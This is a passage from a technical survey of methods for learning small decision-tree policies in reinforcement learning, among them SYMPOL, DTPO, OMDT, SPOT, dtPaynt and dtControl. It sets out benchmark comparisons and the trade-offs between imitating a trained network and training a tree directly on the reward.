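Only the policy has to be readable, so the critic is an ordinary neural network. Marton and colleagues made several changes to keep training stable. If the feature tested at the root changes, many states reach parts of the tree trained on quite different states, and the new policy then collects different data. SYMPOL therefore gathers more experience between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount, and enlarges its batches at the same rate. Starting with little data allows quick exploration, and using more later makes the gradients less noisy. SYMPOL also uses weight decay to keep the feature scores and leaf values small, so that they remain easy to change. Performance fell when Marton and colleagues removed any of these parts.

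### How much return is lost in conversion

To measure the loss from conversion, Marton and colleagues compared the return of each trained policy in validation with the test return of the tree they obtained from it. The copied trees imitate a network in the manner of DAgger, and the rounded trees come from soft trees. Each test figure is an average over 25 episodes from five training runs:

| Task | SYMPOL | Network to copied tree, depth 5 | Network to copied tree, depth 8 | Soft tree to rounded tree |
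|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 → 500 | 500 → 446 | 500 → 476 | 500 → 128 |
| Acrobot | −79 → −80 | −71 → −97 | −71 → −75 | −89 → −205 |
| Lunar lander | −9 → −57 | 256 → −197 | 256 → −150 | −91 → −221 |
| Mountain car (continuous) | 87 → 94 | 95 → 97 | 95 → 96 | −4 → −10 |
| Pendulum | −305 → −323 | −169 → −1,251 | −169 → −854 | −295 → −1,343 |

SYMPOL uses the same tree in validation and testing, so conversion did not cause its 48-point drop on lunar lander. Choosing the best validation result and chance can produce differences of that size. The copied trees lost more than 400 points on lunar lander and at least 685 on pendulum, which is far too much for selection and chance to explain.

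SYMPOL avoids a conversion loss, but its trees can still do much worse than networks. On lunar lander, the networks had a test return of 241 and SYMPOL's trees had −57, which was still better than any of the converted trees. When a small hard tree can't express good behaviour, or gradient training can't find it, SYMPOL's return is already low during training. On acrobot and mountain car, the copied trees of depth 8 did slightly better than SYMPOL's, but they were much larger. After pruning, SYMPOL's trees averaged 50.5 nodes across the five tasks, compared with 60.3 for the copied trees of depth 5, 291.6 for those of depth 8, and 16.5 for the rounded trees.

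VIPER's weights made little difference here. At depth 8, VIPER scored 480 on cart-pole and −169 on lunar lander, close to the scores of the unweighted copies. This agrees with Kohler and colleagues' results on Pong. Marton and colleagues note that VIPER's perfect score in its original paper came from an easier version of cart-pole, which ends after 200 steps instead of 500.

The rounded cart-pole trees scored far below the 499.5 reported by Silva and colleagues. Silva and colleagues reported their best agents from trees with at most 32 leaves, while Marton and colleagues used soft trees of depth 7, which can have 128 leaves. A larger tree has more nodes at which rounding can go wrong, but neither study tested whether this explains the gap.

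SYMPOL had less of an advantage on small grid worlds, where it scored about the same as the copied trees on three of five tasks. It did better on the other two. In a room with a random starting position, it scored 0.964 and the depth-8 copies scored 0.845. In a larger room with a gap in a strip of lava, it scored 0.953 and the copies scored 0.799. The network they were copied from averaged only 0.760 in the lava room, so the copies were imitating a weak policy.

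SYMPOL proved sensitive to unstable training. With A2C, an older and generally less stable policy-gradient method than PPO, its average score fell from −323 to −502 on pendulum and from 94 to 58 on mountain car. The network failed on mountain car with A2C, scoring 0.

SYMPOL also requires the user to set a maximum depth. The tree is complete from the start, with 127 tests and 128 leaves at depth 7, and each extra level roughly doubles both numbers. Pruning after training removes tests whose result is already determined by earlier tests or by the feature's range, but training cannot add a level where one would help. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) stresses the corresponding benefit that gradient descent adjusts all the splits together, whereas CART fixes them one at a time.

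Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, point out that the straight-through gradient optimises a different function from the one that chooses the actions, and that the errors may build up over the many steps of reinforcement learning. In SYMPOL, for example, a state with a feature value of 2.5 still contributes to the gradient for a threshold of 0.5, although no small change to the threshold could change that state's branch. Panda and colleagues instead build a network whose highest output always matches the action of a hard tree, so its exact gradients can train the tree. On tasks with up to ten discrete actions, their trees matched the performance of ordinary networks, but the trees are oblique and therefore harder to read.

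### DTPO: growing a new tree at every update

Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, use policy gradients without differentiating the tree at all. Their method, DTPO, computes how the action probabilities should change in each visited state, then has CART grow a new tree with probabilities close to the improved ones:

1. Start with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability.
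2. Run the current tree for 10,000 steps and estimate the advantage of each action taken, with a neural network as the critic.
3. For each visited state, adjust the tree's action probabilities by one gradient step.
4. Fit a regression tree to the adjusted probabilities, and keep it only if it improves the policy-gradient objective.
5. Repeat from step 2. Every ten rounds, make a copy in which each leaf always takes its most probable action, and test it.
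6. Return the best of these copies.

Suppose the tree gives left and right equal probability in some state, and the agent goes right and does one standard deviation better than expected. With Vos and Verwer's learning rate, the new target for that state is a 73 percent probability of going right. A single target may reflect luck, but each leaf averages many targets. CART then places its splits to separate states where different actions turned out well.

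DTPO fits regression trees, as the Q-value approach does, but avoids the main problem with that approach. An advantage measures an action against what the critic expects from the state, so a slope such as the 10x in the earlier example mostly disappears before CART fits the labels. DTPO also replaces the whole tree in each successful round, so an early mistake at the root need not last, unlike in Conservative Q-Improvement. The leaves hold probabilities during training and must be rounded at the end, but the tests are already hard, and DTPO chooses among trees by their return after rounding.

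Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, with at most 16 leaves per tree. VIPER had the higher average return on ten tasks and DTPO on seven, though some differences were within the margin of error. VIPER copied a DQN, while DTPO is based on PPO, so the networks' scores help to explain the results:

| Task | VIPER | DTPO | DQN network | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation3D | 0.00 | 49.30 | 0.00 | 53.20 |
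| Tiger and antelope | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Cart-pole | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Pendulum (two actions) | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

In the first four rows, the better tree method is the one whose related network did better. VIPER failed on Navigation3D because its teacher had not learned a policy worth copying. The results in these rows therefore reflect the difference between Q-learning and policy gradients at least as much as the difference between imitation and direct training. Giving VIPER a PPO teacher would separate the two effects.

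The last two rows are more informative about the tree methods because both networks did well. On tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, VIPER's tree performed much worse than its teacher, and DTPO found a better tree of the same size. On pendulum, DTPO did much worse than VIPER, even though a good 16-leaf tree exists. With 128 leaves, the two methods performed about equally on average.

DTPO needs large batches because it grows each tree from the latest data alone. A neural network retains earlier experience in its parameters, but a new tree loses any behaviour that the current batch doesn't cover. Vos and Verwer found that batches of 50,000 steps could improve results on harder tasks. In the main comparison, DTPO used about 15 million steps in total, a similar number to VIPER and its teacher combined.

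Like other policy-gradient methods, DTPO can get stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to the policy increases the return. The frozen lake is a maze with holes, and the agent often slips in an unintended direction. As the map grows, the agent gets the reward for reaching the finish less often. DTPO's score fell from 0.73 on the 4 × 4 map to 0.42 on the 8 × 8 map and 0.15 on the 12 × 12 map. The restriction to a tree can't be the main cause of this decline, since the PPO network scored only 0.01 on the largest map. Vos and Verwer suggest adding better exploration, which would give the agent more chances to reach the finish and learn from it.

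## Computing trees with a guaranteed loss when the model is known

Given the frozen lake's map, holes and slip probabilities, a program can calculate the return of any tree without running the agent, whereas DTPO had to find the finish by trial and error. The calculation solves a system of linear equations, one for each state. Standard methods also give the best return that any policy can earn, and the difference between the two returns is the tree's exact loss.

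Imitation and direct training cannot guarantee how much performance a tree loses. A test score from a simulator is only an estimate, and a low score may mean that the tree is too small, that training failed or that the teacher was unsuitable. With a model, a solver can sometimes prove that no tree of the same depth does better, so the tree's size is the only explanation for a low score. The calculation also weights rare accidents by their true probability, even if they would almost never happen in a test run. Researchers in formal verification already have large collections of such models, many of which describe communication protocols.

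### One optimisation problem for the whole tree

OMDT, the method that Vos and Verwer introduced in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, turns the whole task into one mixed-integer linear program. Its central variables are x(s,a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The program maximises the reward these visits earn:

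$$\max \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,R(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} P(s \mid s',a)\,x(s',a)$$

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′,a) is the probability that action a leads from s′ to s. The constraint makes the agent leave each state as often as it starts or arrives there. In the four-cell world, an agent that starts in the upper left and follows the one-test tree has x = 1 for going right in the upper left, 0.99 for going down in the upper right, and 98.01 for going down in the goal. Only going down in the goal earns a reward, so the return is 98.01, as in the table of Q values.

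Without further constraints, this program finds an unrestricted optimal policy. OMDT adds binary variables that choose a feature and threshold for each inner node and an action for each leaf. Additional constraints assign every state to its leaf and set x(s,a) to zero unless that leaf's action is a. The policy must therefore take the same action in all states that share a leaf, and the solver accounts for how that action changes the visits to every other state.

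The solver searches by branch and bound. It fixes some of the yes-or-no choices, lets the rest take fractional values, and solves this easier problem. This gives an upper bound on the return of every tree with those fixed choices. If the bound is no higher than the best return found so far, the solver can discard all of those trees. At any point in the search, the user has a tree and an overall upper bound on the return. When the tree's return equals that bound, the tree is optimal for its size. On the 4 × 4 frozen lake, OMDT proved that no tree of depth 2 has a discounted return above 0.37.

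Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 tasks, using trees of depth 3 and giving VIPER an exactly optimal teacher. A score of 0 is the return of a random policy, and 1 is the unrestricted optimum. These are seven of the tasks:

| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT, 5 minutes | OMDT, 2 hours | Proved optimal for depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Inventory management | 101 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | Yes |
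| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.96 | Yes |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.68 | No |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.52 | No |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.43 | No |

OMDT did better than VIPER on eight tasks, tied with it at 1.00 on three, and did worse on two, one of them by only 0.01. The paper counts the three ties as wins for OMDT, for a total of 11. OMDT proved its tree optimal within two hours on seven tasks.

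VIPER's low scores have different causes on different tasks. On the 12 × 12 lake, the teacher often crosses the right-hand side of the map, so VIPER used leaves to copy its moves there. The small tree's policy never reached that side, and the tree had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left. On XOR, the correct action follows the diagonal pattern in which no first split helps CART. A tree of depth 3 can represent the optimal policy for this task, so VIPER probably fails here because CART splits greedily, not because it imitates a teacher.

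OMDT performs poorly on tic-tac-toe. It adds variables and constraints for every state, which comes to about 61,000 variables and 218,000 constraints for this game. VIPER found a much better tree in 21 seconds than OMDT did in two hours.

### SPOT: holding the values fixed

Large models are hard for OMDT because changing the action in one state changes how often the agent visits the others. *SPOT* breaks this connection by working in rounds. At the start of each round, it calculates the value of every state under the current tree and then holds these values fixed. Every action in every state now has a fixed score,

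$$Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{old}}(s')]$$

and the round looks for the tree with the highest total score. What a state contributes depends only on the leaf it reaches, so the program can handle each state separately.

The search then has to branch only on the variables that describe the tree, and their number doesn't grow with the number of states. SPOT computes an upper bound for a group of trees by giving each state the best leaf it could reach under any tree in the group and adding up the scores. There may be no single tree that gives every state its best leaf, so the sum can be higher than the best tree's score but never lower. Computing this bound takes very little work and can be done in parallel. On a 4,093-state model of the FireWire protocol, one round took a standard solver 11,528 seconds and took SPOT 16 seconds on ten processor cores.

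However, each round's tree is optimal for the fixed values and not for the return. The scores are calculated as if the agent makes one move with the new tree and then goes back to the old one. This can go wrong in the four-cell world with trees that have no tests. Under "always right", both upper cells are worth 0, the lower left is worth 99 and the goal 100. "Always down" has an average score of 98.8, because one step down from the upper left leads to a cell from which the old tree reaches the goal. But an agent that keeps going down gets stuck in the lower left, so the new tree's true average is 49.75, the same as the old one's. The next round makes the same mistake and switches back to "always right".

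*SPOT* includes a proof that the method converges to the optimum if the trees can represent an optimal policy, but small trees often can't. In practice, SPOT returns the best tree from all the rounds. That tree's exact return and its distance from the unrestricted optimum are known, but there is no longer a proof that it is the best tree of its size.

With an hour per task, SPOT found better trees than OMDT on five of nine tasks at depth 3 and on seven at depth 4. The largest model had 7,958 states. Starting SPOT from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes raised its score on some tasks and lowered it on others. On FireWire at depth 3, SPOT scored 0.64 with this starting tree and about zero without it, while OMDT alone scored 0.05. On tiger and antelope, the starting tree lowered SPOT's score from 0.84 to 0.65. Some of the reported gains are large in percentage terms but small in absolute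 terms. On one protocol, an improvement of 506 percent is a rise from 0.0005 to 0.003, where 1 is the optimum.

### dtPaynt: discarding whole families of trees

Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, also avoid solving one huge program, but their method keeps the guarantee. Their tool, dtPaynt, uses a technique called abstraction refinement. It starts with the family of all trees of a given shape and proceeds as follows:

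1. Build a relaxed MDP in which the agent may take an action in a state if at least one tree in the family would take it there.
2. Solve this MDP with ordinary methods. No tree in the family can do better than its optimal policy.
3. If that policy is no better than the best tree found so far, discard the whole family.
4. Otherwise, check whether some tree in the family represents the policy. If one does, it is the best in the family, so record it and move on.
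5. If none does, split the family into two smaller ones and repeat the procedure for each.

Step 4 uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. If they can't, the solver returns a small set of conflicting conditions, often involving only two states. dtPaynt then looks for two trees that differ in one threshold, feature or action, where at least one of the trees gives the right action in each of those states. It splits the family of trees at that difference.

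The four-cell world is again a small example, this time with trees that have no tests and an agent that may start in any cell. The relaxed MDP allows all four moves everywhere, and its best average return is 99.00. A tree with no tests chooses the same move in every cell, so none can represent the optimal policy, which goes right from the lower left and down from the upper right. dtPaynt could therefore split the family into "up or down" and "right or left". The best average return in the first half is 49.75, which "always down" achieves. The upper bound for the second half is also 49.75, so dtPaynt can discard that half without examining its two trees.

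Like CUSTARD, dtPaynt can find behaviour that an optimal teacher would never demonstrate. In a small maze where one move in ten goes wrong, the optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps. In one cell, this tree steers the robot into a wall until the robot happens to slip into the cell above.

If dtPaynt finishes, its tree is the best of the given depth, but in most tests it reached the 20-minute limit first. On ten smaller models, it performed about as well as OMDT. On 11 larger ones, with up to 10,000 states, OMDT never found a better tree than dtPaynt at any depth from 1 to 8. Andriushchenko and colleagues also ran dtPaynt on models with about a million states, and this succeeded when a very small tree was good enough.

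For models that need a larger tree, dtPaynt can shrink an existing tree by searching for smaller replacements for its subtrees. On a network protocol with 1.5 million states, this reduced a tree from 236 inner nodes to 22 in half an hour, with a loss of less than 1 percent. *Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs* (Andriushchenko, Ceska and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a tool called dtNESt, which alternates between learning a tree from an optimal policy and shrinking parts of it.

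### dtControl: solving the model before building the tree

The trees that dtNESt and dtPaynt shrink come from dtControl, which starts from a finished policy, called a controller in this field, and grows a tree that reproduces its action in every state. This usually takes seconds, but the trees can be very large. For a robot in a 5 × 5 × 5 grid, dtControl's tree had 68 inner nodes, while OMDT found one with seven that performed equally well.

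The 2026 version, dtControl 2+ε, no longer copies a policy exactly, but it guarantees that the tree is epsilon-optimal, meaning that its value is within a user-specified tolerance ε of the best achievable. The tool first solves the MDP using Storm, a program that computes exact properties of probabilistic models. It then collects several good actions for each state, so that the tree can use whichever makes it smaller.

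dtControl 2+ε keeps only optimal actions that have some chance of bringing the agent closer to the goal, because other optimal actions can trap it in a loop. Suppose that the agent in the four-cell world only has to reach the goal eventually. Every move in every cell is then optimal, because the agent can still reach the goal afterwards with certainty. A tree that may use any of these moves could send the agent up forever. Where all actions are equally good, dtControl 2+ε also allows a random choice among them, which eventually leads out of any loop.

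Next, the tool removes states in which the choice doesn't matter:

- states that the agent can't reach with any of the remaining actions
- states in which every available action is acceptable
- states from which the agent is certain to reach the same later state whatever it does
- states from which the best and worst possible behaviour differ by at most ε in the final result

The last rule is safer than ignoring small action gaps, since the losses from single moves can add up. The rule compares the best and worst behaviour over the rest of the run, so once the agent enters a state that the rule removes, the total loss from its later mistakes is at most ε. Kinská and colleagues prove that any tree that agrees with the remaining data is within ε of the optimum. On average, less than 1 percent of a model's states remain.

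Finally, dtControl 2+ε grows a tree on these states. It may stop splitting early, and it prunes by replacing a test and its two leaves with a single leaf. Either step can push the loss above ε, so Storm calculates the value of the resulting tree. If the loss is more than ε, the tool repeats the construction with less aggressive settings. Greedy splitting may miss the smallest tree, but the bound on the loss holds for any tree the tool returns.

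### The risk in the five-node tree

dtControl 2+ε cut the hillside robot's tree from 33 nodes to 21 without any loss, and to five at ε = 0.001. The five-node tree accepts the risk of hitting an obstacle on the way up to the top edge. It keeps sending the robot up where moving right would be safer, so several slides to the south in a row can carry the robot into an obstacle. Each slide has a probability of 0.1, so three in a row have a probability of 0.001. Storm's calculation covers every such sequence and confirms that together they lower the chance of reaching the repair site by at most 0.001. Over 100,000 trips, this allows an average of up to 100 additional failures. That may be acceptable if a failure only delays a repair, but not if it destroys an expensive robot.

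### Single-node trees on nearly half the benchmarks

Kinská and colleagues tested the tool on 38 benchmarks, most with 40,000 to 500,000 states. They ran 12 configurations on each and kept the smallest tree. This tree was always smaller than the one from dtControl 2, the previous version, and less than a hundredth of the size on 12 benchmarks. Where both tools finished, it was never larger than dtNESt's tree, and on ten benchmarks it was less than a tenth of the size. dtPaynt solved only 15 of the 38 benchmarks.

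Even a tiny tolerance nearly doubled the number of benchmarks with a tree of at most 15 nodes, from 15 at ε = 0 to 28 at ε = 0.000001. At ε = 0.01, the number was 30, and 18 of these benchmarks needed only one node, which assigns the same action to every state. If that action isn't available, the agent chooses at random among those that are.

These single-node trees are less surprising when the objective is easy to meet. In the four-cell world, an agent that moves at random eventually reaches the goal, so a tree with no tests is optimal if speed doesn't matter. In a benchmark where several processes compete for a shared resource, the process in question reaches the required stage with probability 1 whatever order the scheduler chooses. A single node is therefore enough, although dtControl 2 produced a tree with 171,373 nodes. An engineer can learn from the single-node tree that the scheduler's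 choices don't affect this property, but the tree is weak evidence that difficult control problems have tiny solutions.

In other cases, the tolerance removes behaviour that someone may want to see. In one benchmark, the goal is to minimise the time that two stations need to send their messages over a shared line. At ε = 0.000001, the tree has five nodes, and one of its leaves handles collisions, which occur when both stations transmit at once. At ε = 0.01, the tree has three nodes and no leaf for collisions, so an engineer who reads it would learn only the normal routine.

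The tolerance is also absolute, so it is poorly suited to rare events. If the best controller causes a crash once in 10,000 runs, a tree that crashes once in 100 runs is still within 0.01 of the optimum, even though it crashes 100 times as often. A user who cares about rare failures has to set ε well below their probability.

### Why small trees are hard to find, and when they must exist

Ordinary algorithms can solve an MDP efficiently if the policy may take any form. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that the problem becomes NP-hard when the policy must be a tree of a fixed shape. Their proof uses an MDP in which every state has its own correct action and all other actions lead to a trap, so a successful tree must tell all the states apart. Doing this within the permitted depth is as hard as exact cover, the problem of choosing sets from a given collection so that every element appears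 in exactly one chosen set.

This result concerns the worst case, and some families of problems are much easier. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, prove that every maze with k box-shaped obstacles in d dimensions has an optimal tree whose depth is at most proportional to

$$\log k + 2^d$$

The bound holds for mazes of any size, and the proof includes an efficient way to build the tree. In two dimensions, the construction forms a grid by extending the edges of every obstacle across the whole maze and adding two lines through the goal. Some shortest path to the goal always runs from one grid crossing to the next. The tree first finds the agent's grid cell by binary search over the lines, which takes about log k comparisons in each direction. It then chooses among the cell's four corners by comparing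 the total distance to the goal through each one.

The theorem assumes that each move either works as intended or fails with a fixed probability and leaves the agent where it is. It does not cover the frozen lake or the hillside, because a slip there moves the agent in another direction. The theorem also assumes a tree whose tests may use weighted sums of the coordinates and whose leaves each name a corner to walk to instead of a single move.

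The bound also applies only to the tree's depth. With 100 obstacles, the grid can have about 200 lines in each direction, so roughly 20 comparisons are enough to reach a decision. But it can also have about 40,000 cells, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that many of them can share a leaf. The title's claim that there is no trade-off is therefore proved for the tree's depth but not its size. Mansour and colleagues leave open whether similar results hold for other kinds of noise or for problems other than mazes.

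### What the guarantee covers

All of these tools need a finite model with known probabilities. Cart-pole has continuous states, so someone would first have to divide them into a finite grid, and the guarantee would apply to the grid, not the original task. Even a coarse grid with 100 steps for each of the four features has 100 million states. Other techniques can verify trees in continuous systems directly.

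Larger systems may have too many states to solve, often because a short description contains a parameter such as the number of processes. *1–2–3–Go!* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) solves a few small versions of such a system, learns one tree from their optimal policies, and uses it for versions of any size. In one of its examples, a chain of k blocks has 2k + 3 states, but a tree with one test is optimal for every k. The method often works well, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the tree's loss for versions too large to solve. Running the tree many times can give a good estimate of its value, and therefore an approximate lower bound on the optimum. It can't rule out a much better policy, because that requires a bound on the value of every possible policy.

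When a solver can handle the model, the guarantee usually covers only runs that begin in the specified starting state. OMDT similarly optimises the average over a given distribution of starting states. dtControl 2+ε gains much of its advantage by ignoring states that the agent won't reach from the start. If someone moves the hillside robot to one of those ignored states, the five-node tree still outputs a move, but the move isn't guaranteed to be good.

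The guarantee is also only as accurate as the model's probabilities. If the real hillside is wetter than the modeled one and the robot slides one time in five instead of one in ten, three slides in a row are eight times as likely. The five-node tree could then lose much more than 0.001, and Storm would have to check it again with the new probability.

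## Whether imitation or direct training gives better trees

Most reinforcement-learning tasks come with a simulator but no model that a solver can handle. A developer who wants a tree for such a task has to train it to imitate a trained network or train it directly on the reward. Imitation looks for the tree closest to the network, which may not be the tree that gets the most reward. Direct training looks for the tree that gets the most reward but often fails to find it. Kohler and colleagues published evidence of both problems in 2026, much of it from the four-cell world, where the best tree is known.

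### When an optimal teacher is hard to copy

A tree with one comparison can exactly reproduce only two of the eight optimal policies in the four-cell world. The other six are just as good for an agent that sees its cell. The policy Q-learning finds can depend on how the program breaks ties between actions with equal values. A common rule picks the action listed first.

Kohler and colleagues ran Q-learning on the grid for 10,000 steps, 100 times with ties broken by action number and 100 times with ties broken at random. It consistently reached an optimal policy either way. At several stages of training, they used DAgger and VIPER to copy the current policy into a tree of depth 1. VIPER almost always ended with an optimal tree when ties were broken at random. The copies were optimal less often when ties were broken by action number, because the most likely teacher was then the policy that goes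 left in the goal. That policy uses three actions, and a tree of depth 1 has only two leaves.

The problem is worse because the teacher visits the goal far more often than the other cells. Any single comparison puts the goal in a leaf with either the upper-right or the lower-left cell, and "left" is the wrong move in both of those cells. The teacher reaches the goal within two moves and stays there, so at least 98 of the labels in a 100-step run come from the goal. CART then gives the whole leaf the action "left", although the choice matters only in the other cell.

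VIPER probably also did worse with the fixed rule because the learned Q values of the four actions at the goal become equal only late in training. Until then, the action the agent takes most often there has a higher Q value than the others, which gives the goal some weight. Once all four values are equal, the goal has zero weight and VIPER should be unaffected.

Random tie-breaking and dropping states where every action is acceptable, as dtControl 2+ε does, both largely repair this failure. Neither helps on a task like PotholeWorld, where the best small tree uses a lane that the optimal driver never takes. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) describes the general problem for an expert that sees the full state and a student that sees less. The student, like a tree that groups states into leaves, may copy the expert badly if the expert acts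 very differently in states that the student cannot tell apart.

The objection that imitation optimizes for the wrong target is much weaker when the tree can be large. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), copied trees with up to 1,024 leaves performed about as well as their teachers on most tasks, though not on the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Walker2D. The cart-pole tree kept growing far beyond the size it needed. The objection therefore matters mainly for trees small enough to read.

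### Direct training hides the state from the agent

Kohler and colleagues show that CUSTARD's agent, which sees only the intervals, faces a partially observable MDP, a decision problem in which the agent's observations may not reveal the state. The agent's policy must also be deterministic and memoryless to produce a tree.

Agents in partially observable problems usually do better with memory. Suppose an agent in the four-cell world tests x, finds that it is on the left, and moves right. With memory, it would know that it is now on the right and could go down without another test. A tree starts again at the root after each move, so it has to repeat the test. The standard methods for such problems rely on the history of observations, so they can't be used to train a tree that keeps no history.

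Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard, even with a complete model. Even with only one possible threshold per coordinate, the grid has nine combinations of intervals and six actions, which gives 6⁹, or about 10 million, policies. Finding the best tree of a fixed shape is also NP-hard, so this difficulty is not specific to Iterative Bounding MDPs. Imitation is fast partly because it doesn't try to find the best tree.

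Randomness causes another difficulty. Kohler and colleagues discount tests and moves equally, at 0.99 per step, and pay the agent a reward ζ for each test. The one-test tree is then the best tree for almost any ζ between 0 and 1. At ζ = 0.5, the policies have these average values over the four starting cells:

| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Always down, no tests | 49.8 |
| Tests forever, no moves | 50.0 |
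| Two tests before every move | 65.5 |
| One test before every move | 73.9 |
| Right or down by coin flip, no tests | 98.3 |

The coin-flip policy soon reaches the goal from any cell and uses no time on tests. It is memoryless but not deterministic, so it doesn't give an ordinary tree. A policy-gradient algorithm may learn a similar policy because it searches among random policies. Rounding the coin-flip policy to a single action to make it deterministic reduces its value from 98.3 to 49.8.

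### How a local improvement can ruin the tree

In an ordinary MDP, switching to a better action in one state never lowers the value of another state. This guarantee disappears when the agent can't tell states apart. Kohler and colleagues point to the upper right cell, where an agent would do best to go down at once, although the best tree tests x first. The next table shows what happens if the agent tries this at the root, again with ζ = 0.5:

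| Starting cell | One-test tree | Down once, then the tree | Always down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 72.9 | 73.1 | 0 |
| Upper right | 73.9 | 74.1 | 99 |
| Lower left | 73.9 | 73.1 | 0 |
| Goal | 74.9 | 75.1 | 100 |

Skipping the test once gains about a quarter of a point in three of the cells and loses about three quarters of a point in the lower left. Q-learning averages these effects over the cells where the agent tries moving down without a test, so the move appears better if fewer than about a quarter of the attempts happen in the lower left. An agent that follows the optimal tree spends nearly all its time in the goal, so dropping the test appears better in its own experience.

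But a memoryless policy makes the same choice at every visit to the root, so it can't skip the test only once. It always moves down, and the average value falls from 73.9 to 49.8.

The size of this effect depends on the settings. With a penalty of 0.01 per test and no discounting for tests, as Topin and colleagues' method allows, the test would remain worthwhile as long as the lower left accounted for at least about 1 percent of the attempts, rather than 25 percent. Kohler and colleagues didn't run their grid experiments with these settings, which might have been easier for the algorithms.

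### What the algorithms found on the grid

Kohler and colleagues trained agents on the grid with 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1, repeating each run 100 times. They used Q-learning, policy gradients and Sarsa, which resembles Q-learning but updates its estimates with the next action the agent actually takes. They also tested an asymmetric version of each, which can use the true cell to estimate values during training, as CUSTARD's omniscient Q function does.

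None of the six algorithms found the one-test tree often, and the most common result was a tree with no tests. At ζ = 0.5, ordinary Q-learning produced such a tree in almost every run. The asymmetric versions of Q-learning and Sarsa found the best tree more often than the ordinary versions. The algorithms consistently found the best policy when ζ was below 0 or above 1, but in those ranges the best policy is to repeat one move or to test forever.

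To measure the effect of hiding the cell, Kohler and colleagues fixed ζ at 0.5 and tried many combinations of learning rates, exploration schedules and other settings. Each combination had ten runs of a million steps. Q-learning found the optimal policy in about 3 percent of runs when it saw only the intervals, and in about 50 percent when it also saw the cell. It did equally well on the original grid without any tests.

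These percentages include runs with poor settings, so they measure how easily each problem is solved across settings, not how often a careful user would succeed. With their best settings, asymmetric Q-learning and asymmetric Sarsa found the one-test tree in all ten runs, while policy gradients found it in four. The tree can therefore be learned under partial observability, but the search for asymmetric Q-learning's settings covered 768 combinations, or 7,680 training runs, for a world with four cells.

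Both successful settings started with completely random actions and reduced the randomness over time, which fits the calculation above. Early random actions take the agent to all four cells. Once exploration has almost stopped, the agent rarely tries moving down at the root, so visits to the goal hardly change that action's estimate. Kohler and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The paper's last grid experiment turns the four cells into data points, and the agent has to say which of two labels each point has. The next point is random, whatever the agent answers. With this change, ordinary Q-learning, Sarsa and policy gradients consistently found the best tree.

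In the classification task, the agent cannot influence which data point lies behind an observation. If it knows only that x is at most 1, each label's probability is fixed at its share of the points in that range. The intervals therefore contain everything the agent needs, and the problem becomes an ordinary MDP. In the control task, the agent's policy affects how often it is in the goal rather than the cell above it, so the meaning of the same observation changes as the agent learns.

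Kohler and colleagues conclude that partial observability is the main obstacle. The evidence is good, but both comparisons change something besides observability. In classification, the agent gets its reward immediately and never has to learn the delayed effects of an action. In the version of the grid where the agent sees its cell, it can ignore the tests and just learn to reach the goal.

Full observability is also not enough if the neural networks are inaccurate. Kohler and colleagues showed this in 2023 experiments where CUSTARD failed on small classification tasks.

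### Repeating the cart-pole experiment

Kohler and colleagues also tried to reproduce the 2021 cart-pole results of Topin and colleagues. They kept the 200-step version of the task, the feature ranges and the maximum depth of 2. They tried 12 versions of the Iterative Bounding MDP, with four variants of DQN and two of PPO, and ran each combination 20 times. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks on cart-pole and copied them with DAgger or VIPER.

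| Method | Mean return in 2021 | Best mean return in 2026 | Best single tree in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSTARD with DQN | 198.72 | 53 | 160 |
| CUSTARD with PPO | 199.32 | 139 | 175 |

The mean combines the returns of good trees and useless ones. The most common trees repeated one move or one test forever and had returns of around 10. A typical imitated tree scored 185, and the best one from VIPER reached the maximum of 200. The imitated trees also varied little between runs. Most tested the pole's angular velocity at the root and differed only in the threshold.

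Measuring a tree's return is easy, so a developer could run the direct method 20 times and keep the best tree. With PPO, the 20 runs would take 80 million training steps, and the best tree would score 175, less than a typical tree trained by imitation. Imitation was therefore both better and more reliable on cart-pole.

The replication is weaker evidence that the 2021 results were wrong, because several details differ. Kohler and colleagues note that the original paper doesn't explain how it limited the depth of the cart-pole trees. They either ended the run when the agent made too many tests, gave it a reward of −1, or set no limit. For their PotholeWorld experiment, however, Topin and colleagues describe a limit that makes further tests unavailable. Kohler and colleagues chose not to try this because their definition of an MDP makes every action available in every state. Blocking the tests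 could make learning easier, since the agent would not have to discover the limit by failing.

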